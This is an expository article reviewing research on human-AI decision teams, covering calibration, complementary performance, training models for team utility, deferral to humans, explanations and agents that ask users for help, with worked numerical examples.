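# Microsoft Research studies of human-AI teams: training, explaining and updating AI for the people who rely on it

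## Background: people who decide with an AI's advice

In AI-advised decision making, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. In a hospital, a program may predict which patients will likely return within 30 days of discharge, and a doctor decides what to do about it. In a court, a program may estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and a judge decides on bail. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, give the usual reasons for keeping a person involved. An AI that acts alone may be too risky when the stakes are high, and law or ethics may rule it out. Researchers call the person and the AI a team. Team performance is the accuracy or payoff of the decisions they reach together.

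Between 2019 and 2021, a group at the University of Washington and Microsoft Research published four papers on teams in which a person makes decisions with an AI's advice. They began by criticizing developers for usually picking the most accurate model without considering the person who decides whether to follow its output. In *Creating better AI partners* (2019), a Microsoft article for general readers, they wrote that accuracy on benchmark datasets is not a sufficient measure once people use the AI in their work. Much of a model's accuracy is wasted if the person follows its wrong answers and rejects its right ones.

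### The people and the earlier work

Gagan Bansal, first author of all four papers, was a doctoral student of Daniel Weld at the University of Washington. He interned for several summers at Microsoft Research under Besmira Nushi, Ece Kamar and Eric Horvitz, and joined the lab in 2022, according to Microsoft. Three of the four projects began during his 2018 and 2019 internships, as Bansal (2021) recounts in his dissertation, *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making*.

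In 2019, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied what happens when developers replace a model that people have learned to work with (*Updates in Human-AI Teams*) and, later that year, how people learn where a model fails (*Beyond Accuracy*). In 2020, they turned to training in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* The 2021 paper, on explanations, had closer ties to the university. Tongshuang Wu, another Washington student, shared first authorship, and Horvitz was not an author.

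The Microsoft researchers had been combining human and machine judgments for years before that. In *Combining Human and Machine Intelligence in Large-scale Crowdsourcing*, Kamar, Hacker and Horvitz (2012) worked with Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers classify pictures of galaxies. Software had extracted 453 features from each picture, and each galaxy had an average of about 44 votes from volunteers. Their system, CrowdSynth, learned from past records to predict both the correct class of a galaxy and the next volunteer's vote. Before requesting each further vote, it estimated whether the likely improvement in the final answer justified the request, and it stopped collecting votes when it did not.

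In a replay of the votes on 1,000 galaxies, CrowdSynth needed only 47% of the votes to match the accuracy of using them all. With 23%, it was 95% accurate. Accuracy here mostly meant agreement with the volunteers' eventual consensus, so the result shows that the system could save effort by identifying which galaxies needed more human attention.

CrowdSynth chose when to consult people and delivered the final answer. In *Directions in Hybrid Intelligence*, Kamar (2016) described people in such systems as helpers of the AI and argued that this role would be too limited for critical applications. Her example was the driver of a semi-autonomous car, who takes an active part in the driving throughout instead of waiting for requests. An AI that works with such a person has to account for how it can support a teammate as well as for its own task. The studies that began in 2019 pursue this idea in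 about the simplest form it can take, and in them the person instead of the AI makes the final decision.

### The decision cycle

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal and colleagues illustrate the set-up with a doctor who must decide whether to place a patient in a special outpatient programme. The programme is costly, so she does not want to enrol everybody. A classifier, meaning a model that sorts cases into categories, advises her. The team then repeats four steps:

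1. A case arrives. This is the patient's record, written *x*.
2. The AI recommends an action, *h(x)*: enrol the patient or don't. It may be wrong.
3. The doctor accepts the recommendation or overrides it, and so makes the decision.
4. A reward follows. Its size depends on her decision, on what the best action would have been, and on other costs such as her time.

The team's performance is the sum of the rewards over all patients. The doctor also learns about the AI from each reward, which is a clue to whether she was right to trust its advice.

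This picture is deliberately simple. The doctor either accepts the AI's recommendation or discards it, which leaves out the common case in which advice only shifts an opinion slightly. The doctor also gets feedback after every decision. In a real hospital, feedback is less clear. If an enrolled patient stays well, the doctor can't easily tell whether the programme prevented a readmission or was never needed. Doctors would probably learn an AI's weaknesses more slowly than participants in an experiment with instant feedback.

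### Knowing when the AI is wrong

The error boundary separates the cases an AI gets right from those it gets wrong. Formally, it is a function that takes a case and the AI's recommendation and returns "true" if the recommendation is correct and "false" if it isn't. The more familiar decision boundary separates the patients the model would enrol from those it would not. Suppose, to adapt an example from Bansal and colleagues, that the readmission model is always wrong about young patients with low blood pressure and always right about everyone else. The error boundary then runs around that group, even if the model recommends enrolling some of those patients and not others.

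The doctor's mental model is her belief about which cases the AI gets right. It is also a function from cases to "true" or "false", but it can only use the information she has, which may differ from the AI's. She may know that a patient doesn't take the prescribed medicine, which the electronic record doesn't show, while the AI may have the latest test results and trends. If the AI's mistakes depend on something she cannot see, they will look random to her even if they follow a regular pattern.

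A mental model that doesn't match the error boundary leads a person to reject good advice or accept bad advice. If the doctor has noticed the AI's mistakes about young patients but missed the connection with blood pressure, she will override it for all of them, even those with normal blood pressure, for whom its advice is good. At best this wastes her time, and where her own judgment is worse than the model's, it also makes the team's decisions less accurate. A colleague who hasn't noticed any mistakes will accept every recommendation. Accepting the wrong ones is called over-reliance.

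The AI can help by reporting its confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer. In the 2020 paper, each recommendation consists of an answer and a confidence, such as "enrol" and "85%". Confidence is calibrated if answers given at 80% are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Bansal and colleagues assume that users treat the number as the true probability that the recommendation is correct, so poor calibration can mislead them. Suppose the model reports 90% for 100 patients but is right about only 70 of them, while the doctor alone would be right about 80. If she trusts the reported confidence, she hands all 100 cases to the model and makes ten more mistakes than she would have made alone.

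Calibrating a model takes work, and Bansal cites a long line of techniques for correcting the raw scores of neural networks and other models. Bansal also cites evidence that people have trouble interpreting probabilities. Of 100 recommendations given at a well-calibrated 90%, ten are wrong, and even a doctor who interprets the probability perfectly can't identify those ten from the score, because it is the same for all 100. To find them, she needs a good mental model of where the AI fails, or she needs to examine the patient herself.

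### When a team beats both of its members

Complementary performance is team performance better than that of the person alone and of the AI alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the test as an inequality:

*L*(team) < min{*L*(person), *L*(AI)}

Here *L* is the error that each makes on the same set of cases, so the team's error must be lower than both the doctor's and the AI's when they work alone. A doctor who does better with the AI than without it doesn't meet this standard if the AI would do better still on its own. In that case, if accuracy were the only concern, the hospital should let the AI decide without the doctor.

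Whether a team can do better than either member alone depends heavily on how much their mistakes overlap. The table below uses invented numbers. In the first two columns, the person and the AI are each right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. In the last column, the AI is right on 95.

| Out of 100 cases | Equal skill, mostly different errors | Equal skill, same errors | Much stronger AI |
|---|---|---|---|
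| Both right | 65 | 80 | 76 |
| Only the person right | 15 | 0 | 4 |
| Only the AI right | 15 | 0 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 20 | 1 |
| Better partner alone | 80 | 80 | 95 |
| Always picking the right partner | 95 | 80 | 99 |

If a person and an AI each get 20 of 100 questions wrong and they miss the same 20, choosing between their answers gains nothing. If they share only five mistakes, a team that always chose the correct partner's answer when only one was right would score 95. Bansal therefore describes the ideal team as one whose members' mistakes overlap as little as possible. His experiments offer some support. The AI's errors matched people's errors more closely in judging book reviews than in the other two tasks, and the gain from its advice on book reviews was relatively small.

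Different errors make it possible for the team to outperform each partner, but don't guarantee it. With equal skill and mostly different errors, the partners disagree on 30 cases, and the team's score is 65 plus the number of disagreements it settles correctly. Tossing a coin would settle about 15 of them correctly, giving the team about 80, the same as each partner alone. Always following the AI also gives 80. The team gains only if the person chooses the right partner to follow more often than chance would.

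This is harder when the AI is much stronger than the person. The partners then disagree on 23 cases, and the person must settle at least 20 of them correctly to beat the AI by even one case. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that a weaker partner can still be useful if their errors are independent of the AI's, but the benefit is harder to observe. They therefore chose questions for their experiments on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants.

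The table also makes the person's task look easier than it is, because it assumes she knows where she and the AI disagree. She can know that only by working out every case herself, and then the AI has saved her no work. To save effort, she has to decide whether to accept a recommendation before she has a full answer of her own, relying on little more than the AI's confidence and her mental model. The figure of 95 is a ceiling only for teams that pick one partner's answer. Ferrario and colleagues note that when the answer is a number, or there are more than two options, discussion or averaging can produce an answer that neither partner began with.

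Their main concern is what the test leaves out. A tiny gain counts the same as a large one, and two poor decision-makers can pass by doing less badly together than either does alone. The test also ignores how long a decision takes, who is responsible for it, and whether errors fall more heavily on some groups than on others. They imagine a forensic laboratory where an examiner and a voice-recognition tool are both highly accurate and usually agree. Using both improves the results slightly, but every extra check takes scarce expert time and must stand up in court, so cases pile up. They propose requiring "efficient complementarity", meaning that the reduction in error per unit of cost exceeds a threshold that the institution sets and justifies. That seems right, although it still leaves out responsibility and fairness. So does the payoff calculation in the 2020 paper by Bansal and colleagues,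 but the objection about cost applies less there because the calculation subtracts the cost of human effort.

### What the builder has to decide

An AI that advises a doctor is usually trained only to be accurate. It can instead be trained to maximize team utility, which is the value of the decisions the doctor and the AI make together, minus penalties for mistakes and human effort. Bansal and colleagues found that a less accurate model can achieve higher team utility.

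The doctor may see only the AI's recommendation, the recommendation with the AI's confidence, or both with an explanation. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, adding explanations did not make teams significantly more accurate than showing confidence alone, even though explanations seem like an obvious way to help her catch mistakes.

Finally, the builder will want to replace the model when a better one is available. By then the doctor has spent months learning when to trust the old one. Bansal and colleagues found that a more accurate replacement can make the team perform worse if it fails on cases that she has learned to leave to the AI.

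## Training the AI for the team's result

Developers usually train a classifier to minimize log loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the true answer. Log loss weights every case equally, but if a doctor ignores the model whenever it is unsure, its accuracy on those cases doesn't affect her patients. In the 2020 paper, Bansal and colleagues trained for team utility so that the model would improve on the cases where people follow it.

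### When a rational user accepts advice

To calculate the team's payoff, the builder has to predict when the user will accept a recommendation. Bansal and colleagues add 1 to the payoff for a correct final decision and subtract β for a wrong one. They also subtract λ for the user's time and effort if she solves the case herself, but assume that accepting a recommendation takes none.

| | Correct decision | Wrong decision |
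|---|---|---|
| Accept the recommendation | 1 | −β |
| Solve the case herself | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

They assume that when she solves a case herself, she is right with the same probability *a* every time. She takes the AI's stated confidence, *c*, at face value and chooses the option with the higher expected payoff. She therefore accepts when

*c* − (1 − *c*)β ≥ *a* − (1 − *a*)β − λ

The left side is the expected payoff of accepting and the right side that of solving. Adding β to both sides and dividing by 1 + β gives the rule:

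*c* ≥ *a* − λ/(1 + β)

The main tests assume a person who never errs (*a* = 1), with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, so the threshold is 0.75. Even a perfect doctor should accept advice at 75% confidence, because the effort of solving the case herself offsets half the value of a correct decision. If she were right only 80% of the time, the threshold would fall to 55%.

At these values, the less accurate of two models can be the better adviser, as an invented example shows. Both models are calibrated. Model A gives 40 of 100 answers at 95% confidence and the other 60 at 70%. Model B gives 60 answers at 95% confidence and the other 40 at 50%.

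| Out of 100 cases | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own accuracy | 80% | 77% |
| Cases the doctor accepts | 40 | 60 |
| Cases she solves herself | 60 | 40 |
| Wrong team decisions | 2 | 3 |
| Average team utility | 0.66 | 0.74 |

Accepting an answer at 95% earns 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 on average, and a case the doctor solves earns 0.50. Team utility is therefore 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.66 with model A and 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.74 with model B. Model B's 50% answers don't lower team utility, because the doctor would have ignored model A's 70% answers too.

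The gain comes entirely from saved effort. The team makes one more mistake with model B than with model A, and the doctor alone would make none. Model B still gives a higher payoff because it spares her 20 cases, which adds 10 units, while the extra mistake subtracts only 2. A hospital that considers mistakes much worse would set β higher. With β above 9, the doctor should solve every case herself, and neither model would help her.

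### What happened on real data

Bansal and colleagues tried the method on two synthetic datasets and four real ones. Of the real datasets, two concern credit risk (one from the American credit-scoring company FICO and one from Germany), one concerns reoffending, and one concerns deaths in hospital. On each dataset they trained a linear model and a small neural network, first to minimize log loss and then to maximize expected team utility. They used the acceptance rule to simulate the user, with no human subjects.

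Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly makes small changes to the model in whatever direction reduces the loss. It failed at first because the user solves a case herself when the model's confidence is below the threshold, so the payoff is the same whether that confidence is 55% or 65%. The gradient there is zero, so there is no direction to follow. Models with random starting values were unsure about most cases, so they didn't improve at all. The researchers got around this by starting from the model they had already trained with log loss.

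Expected utility then rose in ten of the twelve combinations of dataset and model. On the German data, it didn't change for the linear model and fell for the neural network. On the hospital data, the retrained linear model made more high-confidence recommendations and gave up some accuracy on cases that the user would solve anyway, as the researchers had hoped.

The researchers also counted utility from actual outcomes, using the payoffs in the first table. By that count, the new training made the team worse on all four real datasets, with both types of model. These are the linear model's results before and after:

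| Dataset | Model accuracy | Expected utility | Utility from actual outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit risk | 0.729 → 0.482 | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 |
| German credit risk | 0.754 → 0.739 | 0.529 → 0.529 | 0.594 → 0.575 |
| Reoffending | 0.669 → 0.499 | 0.485 → 0.500 | 0.520 → 0.500 |
| Deaths in hospital | 0.881 → 0.877 | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.800 → 0.765 |

The two measures differ because expected utility, as the paper defines it, depends on how much probability the model gave to the true answer. With β = 1, an accepted recommendation at 80% confidence has an expected utility of 0.6 if it is right and −0.6 if it is wrong, while the actual outcome scores 1 or −1. Training can raise expected utility by making the model more confident in answers that were already right, without improving any decisions.

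The formula can also push training in the wrong direction. Suppose the model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence and is well calibrated, so 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Accepting them all earns an average of 0.60, compared with 0.50 if the user solves the problems herself. But the formula gives these answers an average of only 0.36, so training on it favours lowering the model's confidence until the user stops accepting them, even though accepting is better. For calibrated answers, this conflict arises between 75% and about 85% confidence.

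That probably explains the FICO result, which Bansal and colleagues present as a case where advice made matters worse. The log-loss model was 73% accurate, yet the team's expected utility was 0.487, below the 0.5 that the person would earn alone. After retraining, the model was unsure about every case and left them all to the person. But in actual outcomes the original team had scored 0.575, clearly better than the person alone, so retraining lost that gain. The figures for reoffending follow the same pattern. The FICO result is therefore poor evidence that some advice isn't worth giving, though the example with β above 9 shows that such advice exists.

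To check whether gradient descent was getting stuck, the researchers cut each dataset down to two features and searched exhaustively for the best linear model. The mismatch remained. When they searched directly for the best actual outcomes, the gains on new data were at most 0.007 on the real datasets, with small losses on the two credit datasets. There was very little to gain with models this simple and a user who never errs. Expected utility improved more when they assumed a less accurate user (by 0.133 on FICO for a user who is right 80% of the time), but they didn't report actual outcomes for that test.

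The 2020 paper shows that the most accurate model isn't necessarily the best adviser, but it doesn't provide a reliable way to train a better one. Its result also depends on a user who accepts advice only when the model's stated confidence is high enough. Real people often over-rely on advice, and they may judge a model by more than its stated confidence. Bansal and colleagues mention Tesla drivers, who may learn to override Autopilot depending on the road, the weather and sun glare. A developer could replace the confidence threshold in the training objective with a mental model like these drivers', but that would probably make the optimization even harder.

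### A test with real people

Mahmood, Lu and Yin tested a simpler method on real users in *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance* (2024). The method builds on evidence that people take advice more readily when they are unsure of their own answer. In training, they weighted each case by one minus the person's estimated confidence, so cases that people are unsure about counted more.

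The task was to sort pictures into ten classes, five of everyday objects and five of dog breeds. To estimate people's confidence, the researchers had 206 people label 500 pictures without help and measured how much they agreed on each one. A neural network then predicted agreement for the other pictures.

In the main experiment, with 130 participants, the specially trained model was 67% accurate, compared with 73% for the standard model. But the people it advised were right 75% of the time, compared with 68% for those advised by the standard model. On dog breeds, which people found hard, the specially trained model was ten percentage points more accurate than the standard one, and its users were nine points more accurate than the standard model's users. On objects, it was only 63% accurate, compared with 86% for the standard model, but its users still scored 86%, apparently because they could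 see for themselves when it was wrong.

This is much better evidence for the idea than the 2020 simulations because it measures how often real people made the right decision. The 75% is also higher than either model's accuracy and the 66% that people reached alone in the pilot, though the pilot used different pictures. However, the researchers deliberately stopped training both models early, at around human accuracy. Fully trained models would have been extremely accurate at this task and left people little to add.

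### Letting the machine decide when to ask

A builder can also reverse the arrangement, so that the machine handles most cases and consults a person about the rest. In *Learning to Complement Humans* (2020), Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar studied a machine that, for each case, either answers alone or incurs a penalty to see a person's answer first. CrowdSynth made a similar choice when classifying galaxies in 2012, but its developers trained its predictions separately from its rule for requesting votes.

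Under separate training, developers first make the model as accurate as possible and then, with the model fixed, work out when to consult a person. Joint training adjusts both together. In one version, the system gives each case a number *q* between 0 and 1 for how much to rely on the person. During training, its answer is a weighted average of the person's recorded answer, with weight *q*, and the model's, with weight 1 − *q*. The loss is the error of this average plus *q* times a penalty for consulting the person. If *q* is close to 1, the model's mistake on that case hardly affects the loss, so training concentrates on the cases the model will handle alone.

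Another version calculates the value of information. It predicts the true answer, the answer a person would probably give, and how its prediction of the true answer would change after receiving the person's answer. The machine consults the person when the expected improvement exceeds the cost of asking. Joint training tunes all three predictions together for the team's result.

The researchers tested both versions on two tasks. The first used 14,000 pictures from Galaxy Zoo. One volunteer's label served as the human answer, and the consensus of more than 30 volunteers served as the correct answer. The second task was to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. A panel of pathologists working under time pressure gave the human answer, and an expert with unlimited time gave the correct answer.

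Joint training matched or beat separate training in most comparisons. On the galaxy task, it cut total loss (errors plus a penalty for consulting a human) by an average of 39% for the simplest value-of-information model and by about 9% for models with a second layer. On the cancer task, the simplest models improved by up to 20% in the blended version and up to 10% in the value-of-information version. Larger models improved by around 2% or not at all.

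Joint training thus helps most when the model is too limited to get everything right and must do worse on some cases to do better on others. It also helped more when Wilder and colleagues counted a missed cancer as twice as bad as a false alarm. For the larger models in the blended version, joint training had made no difference when both errors counted equally, but it reduced the loss by up to 10% when missed cancers counted double. A builder who can get a much better model should probably do that first. Training for the team is more useful when data are scarce or some mistakes are much worse than others.

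In the cancer task, over 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a group containing just 10% of the images. The separately trained model got 29% of that group wrong. The jointly trained model made no errors there, but it made more mistakes on images that the pathologists almost always got right. The overall loss fell by only 2%. Only 127 images had panel answers, so the difficult group contained about 13. Some of the differences between value-of-information models on this task were not statistically significant, although those on the galaxy task were.

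Both tests used recorded human answers. This method suits this set-up better than it suits AI-advised decision making, because here the person answers without seeing the machine's advice, so trust in the machine doesn't affect the answer. But recorded answers don't show how people would work if the machine sent them only hard cases all day.

### Agreeing with users and correcting them

When a person makes the final decision, an AI that specializes in the cases she finds hard may lose her trust by making obvious mistakes on the easy ones, and she may then ignore it on the hard ones too. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) includes this reaction in its model of the user. She keeps her own answer whenever she is confident. When she is unsure, she follows the AI with a probability equal to how often it agrees with her on the cases she is confident about.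 If the AI contradicts her on 30% of those cases, she follows it on only 70% of the cases she is unsure about.

To address this, they train two models. One learns to imitate the user's answers in cases where she is confident, and the other learns the correct answers in cases where she is not. For each new case, the system shows her the more confident model's answer, so it doesn't have to measure her confidence at that moment.

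They tested the pair on the same collection of objects and dog breeds, with simulated decisions based on data from real people. Team accuracy was 75.1%, compared with 69.1% for a standard model and 70.9% for a single model trained for the team. But the pair alone was 82.6% accurate, so the team fell well short of complementary performance, and the simulated user would have done better to accept every answer. The standard model alone was only 69.9% accurate, so some of the team's improvement must come from better advice. A drawback of the design is that when the user is confident and wrong, the imitating model tends to confirm her mistake.

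People who combine the AI's answer with their own, instead of choosing one, may count the same evidence twice. If a doctor and an AI both rely on one blood test, the AI's agreement is weaker evidence than she may think. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, proved that when the overlap in evidence is large, a more capable AI can make someone who double-counts less accurate. An AI that supplies evidence the person lacks can therefore improve the team even if its accuracy stays the same.

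Kong and colleagues' data, however, mainly show people giving the AI too little weight. They analysed 643 people answering multiple-choice questions with help from one of two language models. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight that a perfectly rational person would. The stronger model, GPT-4o, was more accurate alone than the human-AI team. They estimate that better-calibrated trust would add about 2.6 points to the team's accuracy with GPT-4o and almost nothing with the weaker model. The overlap in these data was too small to estimate double-counting well.

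### Agents that ask for help

The question of when a machine should consult a person has come up again with AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks such as finding and ordering a product online. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe an experimental agent from Microsoft Research that Kamar also helped develop. A lead program, the Orchestrator, draws up a plan that the user can edit, then assigns the steps to other programs that browse the web, write code or handle files. It can also assign steps to the user, as another member of the team.

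Hussein Mozannar, the first author, had earlier shown in *Training Human-AI Teams* (2024) how to train classifiers to hand a case to a person when that is best. Magentic-UI instead follows a short written instruction to try to finish the task with the other programs first, and to ask the user if the request needs clarifying or the work is stuck. Mozannar and colleagues settled on the wording through informal testing. They had no data on when an agent should interrupt the user partway through a task, whereas for galaxy classification, recorded answers show whether asking a person would have helped.

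Researchers measured how much a user's help improved an AI agent's results on 162 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that can require web searches, files and code. A language model played the user. The agent completed 30.3% of the tasks alone. It completed 51.9% with a simulated user who had a human-written solution plan for each task, although the agent asked for help in only 10% of the tasks. With a simulated user that had a stronger model but no plan, it completed 42.6%.

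The simulated user did more than answer those few questions, so they can't be credited with the whole gain. It also commented on the agent's plan before work began and, when given the solution plans, supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks. The tests ran on GPT-4o in spring 2025, so they are weak evidence of how much help a current agent would need.

Twelve people also tried Magentic-UI for an hour each. Several wanted it to ask more questions when a request was vague, such as asking about budget or diet before recommending a restaurant. Half thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, but some wanted to approve payments. Only five of the twelve said they would like to use the system frequently.

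Microsoft has since used training to settle part of the decision about when to ask a person. In 2026, Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5* introduced Magentic-UI's successor, which uses a model called Fara1.5 to operate the browser. FriendliAI's *Fara1.5 27B*, a page on the largest version, says that its developers trained it to stop and ask before payments, sign-ins, sending messages and other irreversible actions, even when it could continue. The model is trained to ask every time in these situations, whereas the 2020 method weighed the benefit of each question against its downside.

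The penalty for asking a person a question is also harder to set when she supervises several agents. Wilder and colleagues used the same penalty for every question, but when the person is busy, each question delays her answers to the others. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) showed mathematically in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* that an agent's own uncertainty isn't enough to decide when it should ask. An agent that has other work to do while it waits may do better to ask early. The best order for answering questions depends on all the questions waiting, so no method that scores each agent separately can find it.

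## Choosing what the AI shows: confidence or explanations

Besides its confidence, an AI system can show an explanation of each recommendation, such as the words in a medical note that most influenced its answer. Researchers hoped that explanations would help people notice bad advice. For example, a doctor who sees that the AI relied on something irrelevant can overrule it. By 2021, several experiments seemed to support this hope, because people who received advice with explanations made more accurate decisions than people who worked alone.

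In their 2021 paper, Bansal and colleagues looked at eight such experiments and found that the AI alone would have beaten the team in every one. Four of them are below.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51% | 87% | 75% |
| Predicting a person's income category | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging nutrition | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Predicting house prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

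When the AI is this much better than the people using it, anything that persuades them to accept more of its advice will raise their scores, even if they can't tell good advice from bad. So these experiments didn't show that explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes.

### The 2021 experiment

Bansal and colleagues removed the shortcut by choosing questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Each participant classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from the American law-school admission test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. In pilot studies, people working alone had scored 87% on beer, 85% on books and 67% on the LSAT. The researchers recruited 1,626 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept about 100 in each condition after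 screening.

One group worked alone. Every other group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and most of them also saw one of these explanations:

- **Top answer:** the case for the AI's recommendation.
- **Top two answers:** the same, plus the case for the runner-up.
- **Adaptive:** the case for the recommendation, with the runner-up added only when the AI's confidence was low (below about 89% for the reviews).

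For reviews, a standard program called LIME highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. In one additional adaptive condition, a researcher picked the phrases to highlight instead. No program could explain the LSAT answers well, so the researchers shortened a textbook's explanations for the right answers and made up plausible arguments for the wrong ones.

The pay discouraged participants from blindly accepting the AI's recommendations, at least for reviews. They earned five cents per correct answer, plus 50 cents for scoring above 90% or a dollar for scoring above 95%. Anyone who accepted every recommendation would score 84% and miss both bonuses. The LSAT bonuses came at 30%, 50% and 85%, so participants who did the same on that task would miss only the largest.

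On beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, the AI alone 84%, and people who saw the AI's confidence 89%. People who saw the AI's confidence also outscored both unaided people and the AI on the other two tasks. Their accuracy was a relative 2.2% higher than that of unaided people on book reviews and 20.1% higher on LSAT questions. No type of explanation improved significantly on confidence alone, and phrases picked by a researcher did no better than those picked by LIME. On beer reviews, people who also saw an explanation of the AI's top answer scored 88%. Given the group sizes and the spread of scores, this explanation is unlikely to have a true benefit of even one percentage point over confidence alone.

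### Why explanations changed trust but not accuracy

Explaining the AI's top answer made people more accurate when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, they became less accurate on beer reviews and the LSAT. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. This kind of explanation is an argument for the AI's answer, so it makes wrong answers more convincing too.

The result was the opposite for book reviews. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its top answer explained did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this was because most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, so participants may have stopped trusting it after seeing a few obvious errors. In a sample of written comments, 30% of the book-review participants said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% on the LSAT. The suggested reason is a reasonable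 guess, but the researchers made it after seeing the results.

As intended, the adaptive explanations led participants to agree with the AI less often when it was unsure and more often when it was confident, but their accuracy hardly changed. On each set of reviews, the AI made eight mistakes, seven of them among the 25 recommendations it was least confident in. The other 18 in that group were correct. A participant who became suspicious of all 25 still had to work out the right answers herself, and a highlighted counterargument may not have helped her do so. The eighth mistake was among the confident answers, where the adaptive explanations encouraged her to agree.

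These counts also suggest why confidence was hard to beat. Someone who accepted the AI's 25 most confident beer recommendations would get 24 right. If she judged the other 25 at the unaided rate of 82%, she would get 20 or 21 of them right, for a total of about 89%, which is what the confidence-only group scored. This calculation assumes that the reviews on which the AI was unsure were no harder than average for people, which may be too generous. But it shows how much a confidence score alone can help if it is reliable. The researchers had corrected the model's poorly calibrated scores before the experiment.

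Participants liked some explanations that did not make them more accurate. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the researcher's adaptive highlights rated the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. A developer who used a satisfaction survey to choose between the two designs would therefore pick the explanations.

The study has limits. Results from crowd workers judging beer reviews may not apply to doctors, and the study tested only two kinds of explanation, highlighted words and short arguments. The researchers measured accuracy, but more than a quarter of the participants who mentioned using the highlights said they helped them read faster. People also saw the AI's answer before they had formed their own view, which makes independent judgment harder. The researchers suggested asking for the person's answer first, though this would be slower.

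### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Fok and Weld, who both worked on the 2021 study, later proposed a general reason for its result. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person check the answer. In the paper's maze example, if an AI says only that there is a way through, a person must solve the maze herself or trust the AI. If the AI also draws the path, she can trace it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. Highlighted words in a beer review show what influenced the AI, but a person still has to read the whole review to know whether it is positive.

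Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation let people check the AI's answer in five of them, and in all five the team did better than either the person or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, the team did not. In the remaining three, including two from the 2021 study, the team outperformed both, but it also did so when the AI showed only its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were public.

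*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) supports the theory more directly. Its five maze experiments found that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against what they stand to gain. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard and when they made the AI's mistakes easier to spot. People also over-relied less when a correct answer paid more.

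But many important decisions don't have answers that anyone can check on the spot. A judge can't verify today that a defendant will reoffend next year, whatever explanation the AI gives. Even in the maze, a path that runs through a wall shows only that this path fails, and another may exist. When people can't check the answer, the builder might instead point them to information they are missing. *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making* (2026) presents a method for highlighting information that complements what the person already uses. In an experiment, the method reduced people's errors more than the standard version of SHAP, a common technique that scores how much each input contributed to the AI's answer.

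Another option is to stop using the AI as an adviser. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person decides if they disagree. In every dataset they examined, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. It was also almost always more accurate when the advice came with an explanation. The researchers conclude that people aren't good enough at telling correct advice from incorrect. However, the procedure takes a lot of human time, because the first person has to work through every case and the second has to settle each disagreement.

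### Teams against the better partner

The 2021 teams all beat both partners, which is unusual. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, teams beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better partner by 0.23. Neither showing confidence nor showing explanations made a significant difference.

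Relative skill mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the team beat both by 0.46, but it fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. One set of experiments in the analysis used the same interface for different tasks, and the AI was 73% accurate on each. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. At identifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust advice about it.

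Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The same three researchers have since built a self-updating meta-analysis of generative AI, in which AI agents find the papers and extract the data. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes its October 2026 run, which covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone (by 0.53) and worse than the better of the two working alone (by 0.35), although only 171 results included a test of the AI by itself. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The same comparison made explanations look good before 2021, and it can't show whether people are catching the AI's mistakes or just deferring to it more.

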